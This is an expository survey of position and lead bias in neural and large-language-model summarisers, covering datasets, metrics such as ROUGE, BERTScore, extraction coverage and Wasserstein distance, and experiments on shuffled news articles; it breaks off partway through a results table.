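# Position Bias in Neural Summarisation: Lead Bias and the Decline of Extraction with Document Order

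## Summarisers, their inputs and the meaning of position bias

Position bias is an automatic summariser's tendency to favour content because of where it appears in the input, beyond what the content's importance justifies. A program summarising a news article may rely heavily on the opening sentences, and one given five reports of the same event may take most of its summary from whichever comes first. Researchers noticed the effect in small neural networks trained on news and have since looked for it in large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind today's chatbots. It matters most to people who read the summary instead of the sources, because they cannot tell from the summary which parts of the input had little influence on it.

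### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summariser copies passages from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summariser may use words and phrases that the source doesn't contain, as people do when they write an abstract. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) draws roughly this distinction, and adds that copying large chunks guarantees a basic level of grammar and accuracy, while only an abstractive system can paraphrase and generalise.

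The distinction between extractive and abstractive summarisation matters for position bias because an extracted sentence has a known position in the source. An abstractive sentence may combine details from several places, so investigators have to infer its origin, usually by finding the source sentence that resembles it most. The two types also overlap. See and colleagues built an abstractive model that could copy words from the article, and it reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries in the same dataset.

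### One document or several

Most early neural work dealt with single documents. Multi-document summarisation starts from several partly overlapping texts on one subject. *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three reports on the arrest in Vancouver of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei. The first report contains little beyond the arrest and its date. Beijing's demand for an explanation appears only in the second, and the American extradition request only in the third. A summariser that used only the first report would cover the arrest correctly but miss most of the story.

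A neural summariser reads a single string of text, so multiple documents must first be combined. Fabbri and colleagues limited the input to 500 tokens, which are the words and word fragments into which a model splits its text. For *S* source documents, they took the first 500/*S* tokens of each, gave any quota that a short document left unused to the others, and joined the pieces with a special marker. This method keeps only the beginning of each document, before the model selects any content.

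With a large language model, the joined text goes into a prompt with an instruction. In their question-answering tests for *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a typical layout, with an instruction at the top, then the documents one after another, each with a number and a title, and then the question. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Transformer models, the design behind nearly all current language models, often had windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and the models Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 had windows of about 4,000 to 100,000. When the window is small, truncation can remove late content. When all the documents fit, truncation cannot explain a summary that neglects the last one.

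### References and scores

To judge a summary automatically, researchers compare it with a reference summary, one that a person wrote. The references in the field's usual datasets come from publishers' own habits:

- CNN/DailyMail pairs about 312,000 online news articles with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them.
- XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the single introductory sentence that a journalist, typically the article's author, wrote for each.
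- Multi-News pairs 56,216 sets of two to ten news articles with summaries by the editors of the site newser.com.

In the training portion of Multi-News, 81% of the sets hold only two or three articles, so most are too short for a long decline in extraction from early documents to late ones.

A reference summary reflects one person's choice among many defensible ones. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) measured how far such choices diverge by asking workers to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but at least three of the five annotators agreed on an average of only 0.627 sentences per article. This rose to 1.392 when the summaries had to answer three given questions.

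The standard score is ROUGE, which measures the overlap in words between a summary and a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Dividing the overlap by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. Researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Scores run from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply them by 100.

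Counting shared words can score a paraphrase below a sentence with a different meaning. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars". The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" shares two words with it and earns a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.44, while "consumers prefer imported cars", which means nearly the same as the reference, shares one word and earns 0.25. See and colleagues found that a good one-line summary of an article on migrant smuggling would score zero against its reference. When Kryściński and colleagues had people rate the output of 13 summarisers, the correlation between ROUGE and judged relevance was at most 0.07 with a single reference.

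BERTScore is Zhang and colleagues' answer. It uses a pretrained language model such as BERT to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context, so that "foreign" and "imported" lie close together. For each token of the reference it finds the most similar token in the summary and averages those similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j$$

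Here the *x* vectors belong to the reference, the *x̂* vectors to the summary, and |*x*| is the number of tokens in the reference. Running the same matching from summary to reference gives precision, and F1 combines the two as before. Zhang and colleagues found that the measure agreed with human judgement better than existing measures, but they tested it on machine translation and image captions, so the result applies to summaries only by analogy.

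ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with the reference, not the source, so two summaries can get the same score even if one draws only on the first of five documents and the other draws on all five. For measuring position bias, this limit matters more than the accuracy of either metric.

### The inverted pyramid and Lead-3

Journalists learn to put the most newsworthy facts in the opening paragraphs and follow with detail and background in order of decreasing importance, a structure called the inverted pyramid. Kryściński and colleagues checked how closely CNN/DailyMail articles fit it by asking readers to pick out the most important sentences in 100 of them. Nearly 60% of the important material was in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second third and 15% in the last.

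Lead-3, a summariser that only copies the first three sentences of a document, does very well on news. It scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, while See and colleagues' model, which beat the best earlier abstractive system by at least two ROUGE points, scored 39.53. Two years later Kryściński and colleagues collected 13 newer or comparable systems, and the best of them scored 41.59 against 40.24 for Lead-3. Simple baselines were also hard to beat before neural summarisers. In the 2001 and 2002 evaluations at the Document Understanding Conference, no system beat the baseline on single news articles by a statistically significant margin.

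The pyramid explains only part of this. See and colleagues pointed out that an article of 39 sentences offers many equally valid sets of three or four highlights, so when a summary is scored by its word overlap with a single reference, the safe guess, which is the opening, scores best on average. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) notes that in many CNN/DailyMail articles the fourth sentence is "scroll down for video", and that in such cases the three sentences above it often suffice as a summary.

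How much the baseline owes to the dataset becomes plain when the dataset changes. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, compared the opening of the article with an "oracle", which picks the sentences that score best with the reference already in hand. The figures are ROUGE-1:

| Dataset | Opening of the article | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 29.15 | 50.38 |
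| DailyMail | 40.68 | 55.12 |
| New York Times | 31.85 | 52.08 |
| XSum | 16.30 | 29.79 |

Even on DailyMail the opening scores well below the oracle, so a better summariser could use material further down. XSum's figure is low partly because each article's introductory sentence serves as the reference and the summariser gets only the rest, so the "opening" in that row is the sentence after the real one. In addition, 36% of the words in XSum's references don't appear in the article, against 17% for CNN and DailyMail, which lowers the scores of every method that copies.

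### When leaning on the opening counts as bias

Lead bias is position bias towards the beginning of the input, either the first sentences of an article or the first of several documents. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) pointed out in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* that the term had been used for years without a formal definition. Most work implicitly assumed that a summariser has lead bias if most of its sentences trace back to the first few sentences of the article. This test misses models that draw on the end of an article for no good reason. It also labels a model biased for summarising a news story sensibly, since news stories usually put the most important information first.

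A ten-sentence report on a closed bridge might give the closure and its cause in the first two sentences and the reopening date in the ninth. A model writes its summary from the first two sentences. If the editor's reference summary also draws on those two, is the model biased?

Chhabra and colleagues count a summary as position-biased only when it relies heavily on parts of the input that the human references do not use. If the references rely on the opening of an article, a model that does the same is not biased, but a model that favours the end is. If the references had instead used sentences one and nine, the first model's output would count as biased. Their example is a story about a man who loses his phone on a kayaking trip and finds it hours later in the mud of the riverbank. The human summary includes the recovery, which comes at the end of the story, while the model's summary stops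 at the loss.

This definition avoids the mistake of blaming a summariser for the way journalists write, and it treats every part of the input alike. It also makes bias measurable, as the distance between the positions that models draw on and the positions that references draw on.

If five readers can hardly agree on a single important sentence, one editor's selection is an unreliable reference for any particular article, although averaging over thousands of articles helps. A deeper problem is that a model can match the references for the wrong reason. Lead-3 selects sentences only by position, yet it would differ only moderately from the references on a news dataset where they favour the opening. The same rule would fail badly on a legal document or a book, which Kryściński and colleagues note have no inverted pyramid. Agreement with references shows that a model selected from the right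 places on that dataset, but not whether importance or position guided the choice. To find that out, an investigator has to move the content and check whether the summary changes.

Position bias is a summariser's tendency to use content because of where it appears in the input, beyond what the content's importance or the human references would justify.

The journalistic defence of lead bias is weaker when there are several documents. Each article may be an inverted pyramid, but a set of articles has that structure only if it has been sorted, as when a search engine ranks its results. If the order is arbitrary, there is no reason for the summary to favour the first document. Extractive fragment coverage (extraction coverage), a measure of copying that Grusky and colleagues defined in 2018 and Fabbri and colleagues applied to Multi-News, can be calculated for each document to check whether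 summaries copy more from the first one anyway.

### The U-shaped pattern

Position bias can also favour both ends of an input over its middle. The best-known evidence for this U-shaped pattern comes from question answering. Liu and colleagues gave models 2,655 real Google search queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared in the list. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first (a primacy effect) or last (a recency effect) and dropped in between.

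For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo the drop could exceed 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, its accuracy fell below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. Given only the passage with the answer, it scored 88.3%. A larger context window did not help by itself. On inputs that fitted both versions, the one with a 16,000-token window had almost the same accuracy curve as the ordinary one. The curve's shape did vary with model size among Meta's Llama-2 models, with only a recency effect at 7 billion parameters and a U-shaped curve at 13 and 70 billion.

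Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler task, in which the model looks up a random key in a list and returns the value beside it. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every position, while the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst with 300 pairs. Stating the key before the list as well as after it brought every model close to perfect. The same change hardly altered the results on real questions, so difficulty locating a passage is probably not the whole explanation.

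These findings need some care when applied to summarising. A model that misses the passage needed to answer a question gets the answer wrong, but one that neglects the middle document in a summary may be right to do so if that document adds little. The models tested are also several generations old, and the U-shaped pattern was already less regular a year later. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for models with long context windows, placed the needed fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. Some, including Llama-3, still did comparatively well with text at the beginning, but on long inputs a fact in the middle was often easier to use than one at the start.

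## How position effects are measured

Researchers have traced abstractive summaries back to their input using copied words, similar sentences, questions that a reader could answer from the summary, and how strongly each document supports the summary. These methods can give different results for the same summary, and part of the dispute over whether large language models neglect the middle of their input is about which method to use.

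### Extraction coverage

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *NEWSROOM*, introduced extraction coverage to describe how much 38 news publishers copied from their own articles when they wrote short summaries of them. The calculation goes through the summary from left to right:

1. At the current word, find the longest run of words starting there that also appears, unbroken, in the source.
2. If there is one, record it as a copied fragment and continue after its last word.
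3. If there is none, count the word as new and move to the next.

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that fall in copied fragments:

$$\text{Coverage}(A,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F(A,S)} |f|$$

Here *A* is the source, *S* the summary, *F*(*A*,*S*) the set of copied fragments, and the bars give a length in words. A companion measure, density, squares the length of each fragment and so gives long copied passages more weight:

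$$\text{Density}(A,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F(A,S)} |f|^2$$

Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words. Its coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven copied words were scattered singly, coverage would be the same but density would be only 0.7, so density helps to distinguish copied passages from accidental overlap.

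The paper's text and pseudocode define the measure differently. In the text, a single shared word counts as a fragment. The pseudocode accepts a match only if it is at least two words longer than the best one so far, which rules out one-word matches. Implementations based on the two versions can therefore give the same summary different scores.

Grusky and colleagues compared each summary with one article. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) took sets of about ten passages from opinion articles, scored the coverage of each passage separately and plotted the average against the passage's position in the input.

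A small invented case shows what the numbers mean. The summary is "The city closed the harbour bridge after engineers found cracks", which has ten words. The input consists of three one-sentence documents:

- Document 1: "The city closed the harbour bridge on Monday, and traffic backed up for miles."
- Document 2: "Engineers found cracks in two cables of the bridge."
- Document 3: "Ferry operators added boats for the commuters who normally use the harbour bridge."

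| Document | Copied fragments | Coverage | Density | Coverage by words found in only one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the city closed the harbour bridge" | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | "the", "the", "bridge", "engineers found cracks" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | "the", "the harbour bridge" | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Document 3 scores 0.4 even though the summary contains none of its news about the ferries, because both texts use the word "the" and name the same bridge. Any report of the same event would get some score from this kind of overlap, and a longer report would usually get more because it contains more common words. The three scores add up to 1.6, so they are not shares of the summary.

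The last column counts only terms that appear in a single input document, a correction Deas and McKeown applied when they studied the effect of document length. This removes the floor, and the scores can no longer add up to more than one. It also discards everything the sources agree on, which is often the main news. In the toy case, document 1 scores nothing for "harbour bridge" even if the model copied the phrase from it.

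Deas and McKeown used ordinary coverage to analyse position. They shuffled the passages within each political side and ran every set twice, once with a left-leaning passage first and once with a right-leaning one. With shuffled input, the average floor should be about the same at every position, so a downward slope still points to a preference for early documents. However, the floor makes the decline look proportionally smaller than it is. If coverage falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the floor is 0.35, the part above the floor shrinks by two thirds, from 0.15 to 0.05.

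Deas and McKeown cut every model's output to its first sentence because their human-written references were one sentence long. If a model covers the documents in input order, its first sentence will draw more on the early ones, so the cut will exaggerate the bias. Coverage also does not detect paraphrase. A model that copies from the first document and paraphrases the fifth produces the same curve as one that copies from the first and ignores the fifth.

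### Counting bigrams and aligning sentences

Extraction coverage gives one score for a whole document, so it is little help when the input is a single long report. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses two methods that locate content more precisely.

The first method tracks bigrams, pairs of adjacent words. Ravaut and colleagues listed the distinct bigrams in a summary, found every place where each one occurs in the source, divided the source into 20 bins with equal numbers of words, and plotted the fraction of matches in each bin as a curve. They drew the same curve for the reference summaries, and a flat line for a summariser with no position preference.

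Counting every occurrence gives too much weight to names and stock phrases. If a report on interest rates mentions the "Federal Reserve" thirty times, one use of the name in the summary adds thirty matches, wherever the model found the fact it reported. Rephrasing, by contrast, produces too few matches. In a sample of XSum articles, *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024) found that 83% of the bigrams in the human-written summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 50% for CNN/DailyMail. A bigram curve for XSum therefore describes less than a fifth of the summaries' bigrams.

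The bins span the whole source even when it is too long for the model to receive in full. The government reports in Ravaut and colleagues' test average about 11,000 tokens. A model with a 4,000-token window gets little more than the first third of such a report, so truncation alone will skew its bigram curve towards the start.

Their second method considers only the text that fits in the window. It looks for the set of source sentences that together best match the summary:

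1. Pick the source sentence with the highest ROUGE-1 F1 against the summary.
2. Add whichever remaining sentence raises the score of the combined set the most.
3. Stop when no addition raises it.

In the bridge example, documents 1, 2 and 3 score 0.50, 0.53 and 0.35 on their own, so the procedure starts with document 2. Adding document 1 raises the score to 0.55, whereas adding document 3 would lower it to 0.44. Adding document 3 to the first two would lower the score to 0.39, so the procedure stops. It traces the summary to documents 1 and 2 and leaves out document 3, which contributed nothing. Plain coverage could not do this.

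However, this result is sensitive to document length because F1 penalises extra words. Two more unrelated words in document 1 would have kept the combined score below 0.53. The procedure would then have stopped after document 2 and recorded no contribution from document 1, which supplied six of the summary's ten words.

Ravaut and colleagues sorted the selected sentences into ten bins, each with the same number of sentences. They warned that the bins are not comparable between models, because a preference for the end of the input can mean a preference for different parts of a document. The last tenth of a 4,000-token window lies about a third of the way through an average government report, while GPT-3.5's 16,000-token window fits the whole report.

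The same alignment can test whether quality depends on position. Ravaut and colleagues applied it to the reference summaries, used the average position of the aligned sentences to locate the important content, and correlated that position with the quality scores of the model's summaries. A negative correlation means that summaries get worse as the important content moves later. The average can mislead, because a reference that draws only on the first and last paragraphs has an average position in the middle, from which it took nothing. The quality scores may also be unreliable, since GPT-3.5 was one of the judges and, as Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge, has trouble with the middle of long inputs itself.

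### Comparing position distributions

After locating summary sentences in the article, researchers measure how far a model's pattern of locations departs from that of human summaries. Chhabra and colleagues define position bias through this comparison. They matched each summary sentence to the most similar article sentence using TF-IDF, a form of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. Then they divided each article into ten segments and counted the matches in each.

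Articles rarely divide evenly into ten segments, so the earliest segments take the leftover sentences. An article of 33 sentences has three segments of four sentences followed by seven of three. The effect is larger for short articles. One with 19 sentences, about the average for XSum, has nine segments of two and a final segment of one, so a summariser that chose sentences at random would appear to favour earlier segments over the last. The same segments are used for the reference summaries, so comparing model and reference is still fair, but the model's curve can mislead on its own.

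Chhabra and colleagues measured the gap between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share moved multiplied by the number of segments it travels. For ordered segments it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

$$W = \sum_{j} \left| P_j - Q_j \right|$$

Here *P*ⱼ and *Q*ⱼ are the reference's and the model's total shares up to and including segment *j*. Suppose that an article has four segments:

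| Segment | Reference share | Model share | Reference, cumulative | Model, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so the distance is 0.6 segments. Matching the reference would mean moving 0.3 of the model's content out of the first segment, with 0.1 going to each of the other three. These moves cover one, two and three segments, so the total is also 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6.

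The Wasserstein distance does not show whether a model favours earlier or later text than the reference. A model with shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 is also 0.6 segments from this reference, but it favours later text. Average positions show the direction, since the reference averages segment 2.0, the first model 1.4 and this second one 2.6. However, models with different distributions can have the same average. A model with shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 also averages 2.0, even though it uses both ends more than the reference and the third segment less, and its Wasserstein distance from the reference is 0.2. An average or median near the centre is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the middle of its input.

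*PoSum-Bench*, by Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, introduces a measure based on sentence similarity that gives both the direction and the size of position bias in conversation summaries.

Some researchers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative shares, which is 0.3 in the table. It has a significance test, but with thousands of sentences even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The distances have no agreed threshold for "biased", and they depend on the unit. A shift of 0.6 segments out of four is 0.15 of the article's length, so values from different papers can be compared only on the same scale.

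The distance compares distributions pooled over a whole dataset, so errors in individual articles can cancel out. For example, if the reference summaries draw on the opening of one article and the ending of another, and the model does the reverse, the pooled distance is zero even though the model chose the wrong part of both articles.

The choice of matching method seems to matter less, at least among similar methods. When Chhabra and colleagues replaced TF-IDF with ROUGE-1 on Reddit posts, the distance for Llama-2 rose only from 0.044 to 0.046. On XSum, they allowed each summary sentence to match two or three source sentences instead of one. The trends held, and the lead bias became slightly stronger. Both TF-IDF and ROUGE-1 depend on shared words, though, so their agreement does not show that either can handle paraphrase.

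### Attribution with a cross-encoder

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, argued that word matching fails on summaries written by large language models, which rephrase heavily, and that some reported position effects are products of this failure. They used a cross-encoder, a neural network that reads two sentences together and scores how close they are in meaning. BERTScore, by comparison, processes the two texts separately. Their cross-encoder was a ready-made model for rating sentence similarity, which they did not train further. The method has four steps:

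1. Score every summary sentence against every source sentence.
2. For each summary sentence, sort the source sentences by score and find the largest drop between neighbours. This is the elbow point, and everything below it goes.
3. Of the remaining sentences, keep those whose score exceeds the mean of all the scores by more than half a standard deviation.
4. If no sentence qualifies, keep the one with the highest score.

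Suppose six source sentences score 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.05 against one summary sentence. The largest drop comes just before the last score, so the elbow removes only the last sentence. The mean is 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.19, which puts the threshold at about 0.57 and leaves the first two sentences. If the scores were 0.90, 0.84, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.21, the elbow alone would isolate the top two. Rahimi and colleagues wanted an adaptive threshold because all the scores are low when a summary is very abstractive, so a fixed cut-off would select too few sentences.

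Rahimi and colleagues checked the method against human annotations that Suhara and Alikaniotis had collected. Expert annotators had read news articles with their summaries and marked each article sentence that would be valuable for writing the summary. The annotators' agreement was 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the results, precision is the share of selected sentences that the annotators had also marked. NDCG measures how close to the top the method ranks the marked sentences, with 1 as the best score. The last column is the Wasserstein distance between the method's distribution of sentence positions and the annotators'.

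| Dataset | Method | Precision | NDCG | Distance from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Bigrams | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| XSum | BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| XSum | Cross-encoder | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bigrams | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Cross-encoder | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Annotators marked about 30% of the sentences in the XSum articles and about 16% in CNN/DailyMail, so selecting sentences at random would give a precision of about 0.3 and 0.16 respectively. Bigram matching is better than chance, but half the sentences it selects on XSum are wrong. The last column matters most for studying position, and BERTScore comes close to the cross-encoder in that column on both datasets. Most of the improvement on XSum comes from no longer using bigram matching.

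Rahimi and colleagues found that bigram matching gives too little weight to the beginnings of articles and too much to the endings. This error could create or exaggerate a preference for the end, but it cannot explain a preference for the beginning, because correcting it would make that preference stronger.

It is less certain how well the validation carries over to other data. Suhara and Alikaniotis annotated 2,000 pairs of articles and summaries but discarded those whose summary a person could not have written from the article alone. That left 1,211 pairs, only 238 of them from XSum. The discarded summaries are a hard test for any attribution method because some of their content has no source in the article. The cross-encoder method would still assign it a source, because its fourth step always returns a sentence. The remaining articles were all short, single news stories in English, averaging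 10 to 12 sentences. Rahimi and colleagues then applied the method to scientific papers and government reports with hundreds of sentences, where a superficially similar sentence is much easier to find.

They reported precision but not recall, the share of annotator-marked sentences that a method finds. Their own example shows why recall matters. Annotators traced a summary about prominent Liberal Democrats losing three strongholds in the Scottish Highlands and Islands to two sentences in the article, including the first. Bigram matching selected an unrelated sentence, and BERTScore selected four, one of them correct. The cross-encoder selected one correct sentence, giving it 100% precision, but it missed the opening sentence, so the recorded position is later than the true one.

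They also compared their elbow rule with three other thresholds on the same annotations and kept the best, so the final scores are probably slightly too high. Simple word overlap may be stronger than the bigram row suggests. When Suhara and Alikaniotis ranked sentences by ROUGE, they got an NDCG of about 0.85 on XSum and 0.90 to 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, close to the cross-encoder's 0.86 and 0.91. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers report different BERTScore figures on XSum and may not have calculated NDCG the same way.

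Suhara and Alikaniotis proposed a more direct source attribution method called perplexity gain. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. They removed one sentence at a time from the article and recorded how much the perplexity of the summary rose. Perplexity gain was the best method on XSum, with an NDCG of 0.90, but ROUGE and BERTScore did better on CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries copy more from the articles. The method requires the model's probabilities, and it is likely to struggle with several documents on one event. If two documents state the same fact, removing the sentence from one barely raises the perplexity, so neither sentence is identified as a source.

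Averaged attention weights, which a model assigns to input tokens as it writes, are a poor guide to which parts of the article were used in a summary. They did worse than a baseline that ranks the article's sentences without using the summary.

Every method of this kind also understates the influence of the sentences it leaves out. Suhara and Alikaniotis gave a summariser only the sentences of XSum articles that annotators had judged sufficient for a person to write the summary. Its ROUGE-1 score fell from 53.40 to 48.36, so the omitted sentences had helped.

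### Questions and faithfulness

Question-based source coverage measures whether a document's information reached the summary, regardless of which sentence the model used. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) collected 245 news stories with ten articles each and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write questions that the articles answer differently. After human checks, the set had an average of 2.49 questions per story. A summary's coverage depends on how many of the collected answers it contains. With so few questions for ten articles, many articles have no question of their own.

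*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage with ten questions about each article, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A question counts as covered if it can be answered from the summary and the answer matches the article's. Plotting the share covered for each article against its place in the input gives a position curve that does not penalise paraphrase. *LongSumEval* (2026), designed for single long documents, uses a looser rule, in which coverage is the share of questions that can be answered from the summary. It also ranks the questions by importance, so investigators can check whether a summary has the main facts before the minor ones. Padmakumar and colleagues' questions are not ranked, and a summary may be right to skip some of them.

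In this method, a language model, GPT-4o, judges the summaries. Padmakumar and colleagues compared 100 of its decisions with those of human annotators, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time on whether a summary answered the question and 95.3% on whether the answer was correct. If errors at that rate are equally common at every position, they mostly make differences between positions harder to see. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and was one of the four summarisers tested, so any tendency to favour certain kinds of fact could raise its own score.

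Shared facts set a minimum score here too. If articles 1 and 7 both give the date a strike began, a summary that took the date from article 1 also answers the question written about article 7. The result shows that the reader learned the fact, but not which article the model used.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) measures how much of the content of human-written references appears in a model's summary, according to each video's position in the input. The overall level of such scores depends on how a model writes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fluent summaries but scored low in some settings, apparently because its summaries were shorter and more abstract. The same model's scores can still be compared across positions, since the same scoring rule applies to each.

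Huang and colleagues also used faithfulness as a stand-in for how much a model drew from each article. They asked GPT-4 to rate on a five-point scale how well each article alone supports the summary, and took a higher rating as a sign of greater use. This works when a summary comes mainly from one or two articles. If a summary combines one fact from each of ten articles, no single article supports much of it, so the method gives its lowest ratings to the broadest summaries. And if the summary reports only what all ten agree on, every article supports it fully, whichever one the model copied.

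The ratings are noisy. Their correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was only 0.21 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings, while the best rating method for coverage reached 0.37. Huang and colleagues also doubled the length of summaries by repeating their text, which should not affect a faithfulness rating. GPT-4 preferred the original in 41% of cases and the repeated version in 21%. When it compared two summaries side by side, it favoured whichever came second, which is itself a position bias. Specialised faithfulness metrics can be erratic as well. Deas and McKeown describe two summaries without noticeable errors that scored 0.8 and 94.4 out of 100 on a metric called AlignScore.

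### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary copy more from some documents than others? | Extraction coverage for each document | A floor from shared words, and no credit for paraphrase |
| Where in a long text does the copied wording occur? | Bigram bins | Repeated phrases, and text outside the model's window |
| Which sentences does a rephrased summary rest on? | Cross-encoder, or perplexity gain if the model's probabilities are available | Missed sentences, and invented content that still gets a source |
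| How far does a model's pattern differ from a human one? | Wasserstein distance, with average position for the direction | Errors that cancel across articles |
| Does each document's information reach the reader? | Question-based source coverage | Trivial questions and errors by the judge |
| Does each document support the summary? | Faithfulness ratings | Low scores for summaries that combine many sources |

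Whichever method they choose, investigators have to reorder the documents to separate position from importance. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) presents sets of three articles in all six possible orders and scores each summary's similarity to each article with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a faithfulness metric called SummaC. An article's length, its importance and the common words that give it a minimum score are the same in all six orders, so if its average score changes with its place in the input, position is the likely cause.

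## Lead bias in summarisers trained on news

A neural extractor scores each sentence of an article and copies the highest-scoring ones into the summary. It learns to score from thousands of articles paired with reference summaries. If those articles are news, an extractor can do well just by recognising their opening sentences. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tested whether the extractors of the time had learned much else, and some tried to train them to rely less on the opening sentences.

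### Training on shuffled sentences

Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained several extractors on six datasets. The three news datasets were CNN/DailyMail, the New York Times and articles from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). The others were personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings (the AMI corpus) and medical papers from PubMed. On CNN/DailyMail, 58% of the sentences that one extractor picked appeared in the lead, defined here as the first 100 words of the article. An extractor with a different design shared 87.8% of its choices with the first.

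A good extract relies much less on the article's opening. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) calculated that only 27% of the sentences in oracle extracts from CNN/DailyMail, which are selected using the reference summary, are among the article's first three. BanditSum, an extractor trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as its reward, took 70% of its sentences from there. The oracle is a rough guide, since one extra matching word can lead it to select a later sentence, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

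To see whether extractors recognised important content or only the start of an article, Kedzie and colleagues shuffled the sentences of every training document and then tested on documents in their normal order. An extractor trained this way cannot learn where the important sentences usually are. The figures are ROUGE-2 recall:

| Dataset | Copying the opening | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled text |
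|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| DUC | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| AMI meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| PubMed papers | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

After shuffled training, the extractor performed worse than copying the opening on all three news datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, its overlap with the lead fell from 58% to 35.2%, but the extractor didn't find better sentences elsewhere.

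Kedzie and colleagues concluded that position dominates learning on news but not in other domains. Their table only partly supports this. Scores on PubMed fell by 16%, about the same proportion as on CNN/DailyMail. Scores on Reddit and AMI held up, but those test sets contain 48 and 20 documents, too few to rule out a modest effect.

A further test hid whole classes of words from the extractor. Without nouns, its score fell by 0.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.4 on the New York Times, but from 5.5 to 3.8 on the meetings. Since the news scores barely changed without the words that name who or what an article is about, the extractor is probably relying on something other than content when it summarises news.

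Shuffling destroys the flow of a text as well as the position of its sentences, so the drop on news might have come from lost context. Grenander and colleagues dealt with this by training and testing BanditSum on several rearranged versions of CNN/DailyMail. In one version the sentences ran in reverse order, and in another an unrelated sentence from a different article stood at the top. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

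| Trained on | Tested on original | Tested on shuffled | Tested on reversed | Tested with unrelated first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Lead-3) | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 | 27.67 |
| Original articles | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 | 31.71 |
| Shuffled articles | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 | 29.97 |
| Reversed articles | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 | 21.63 |

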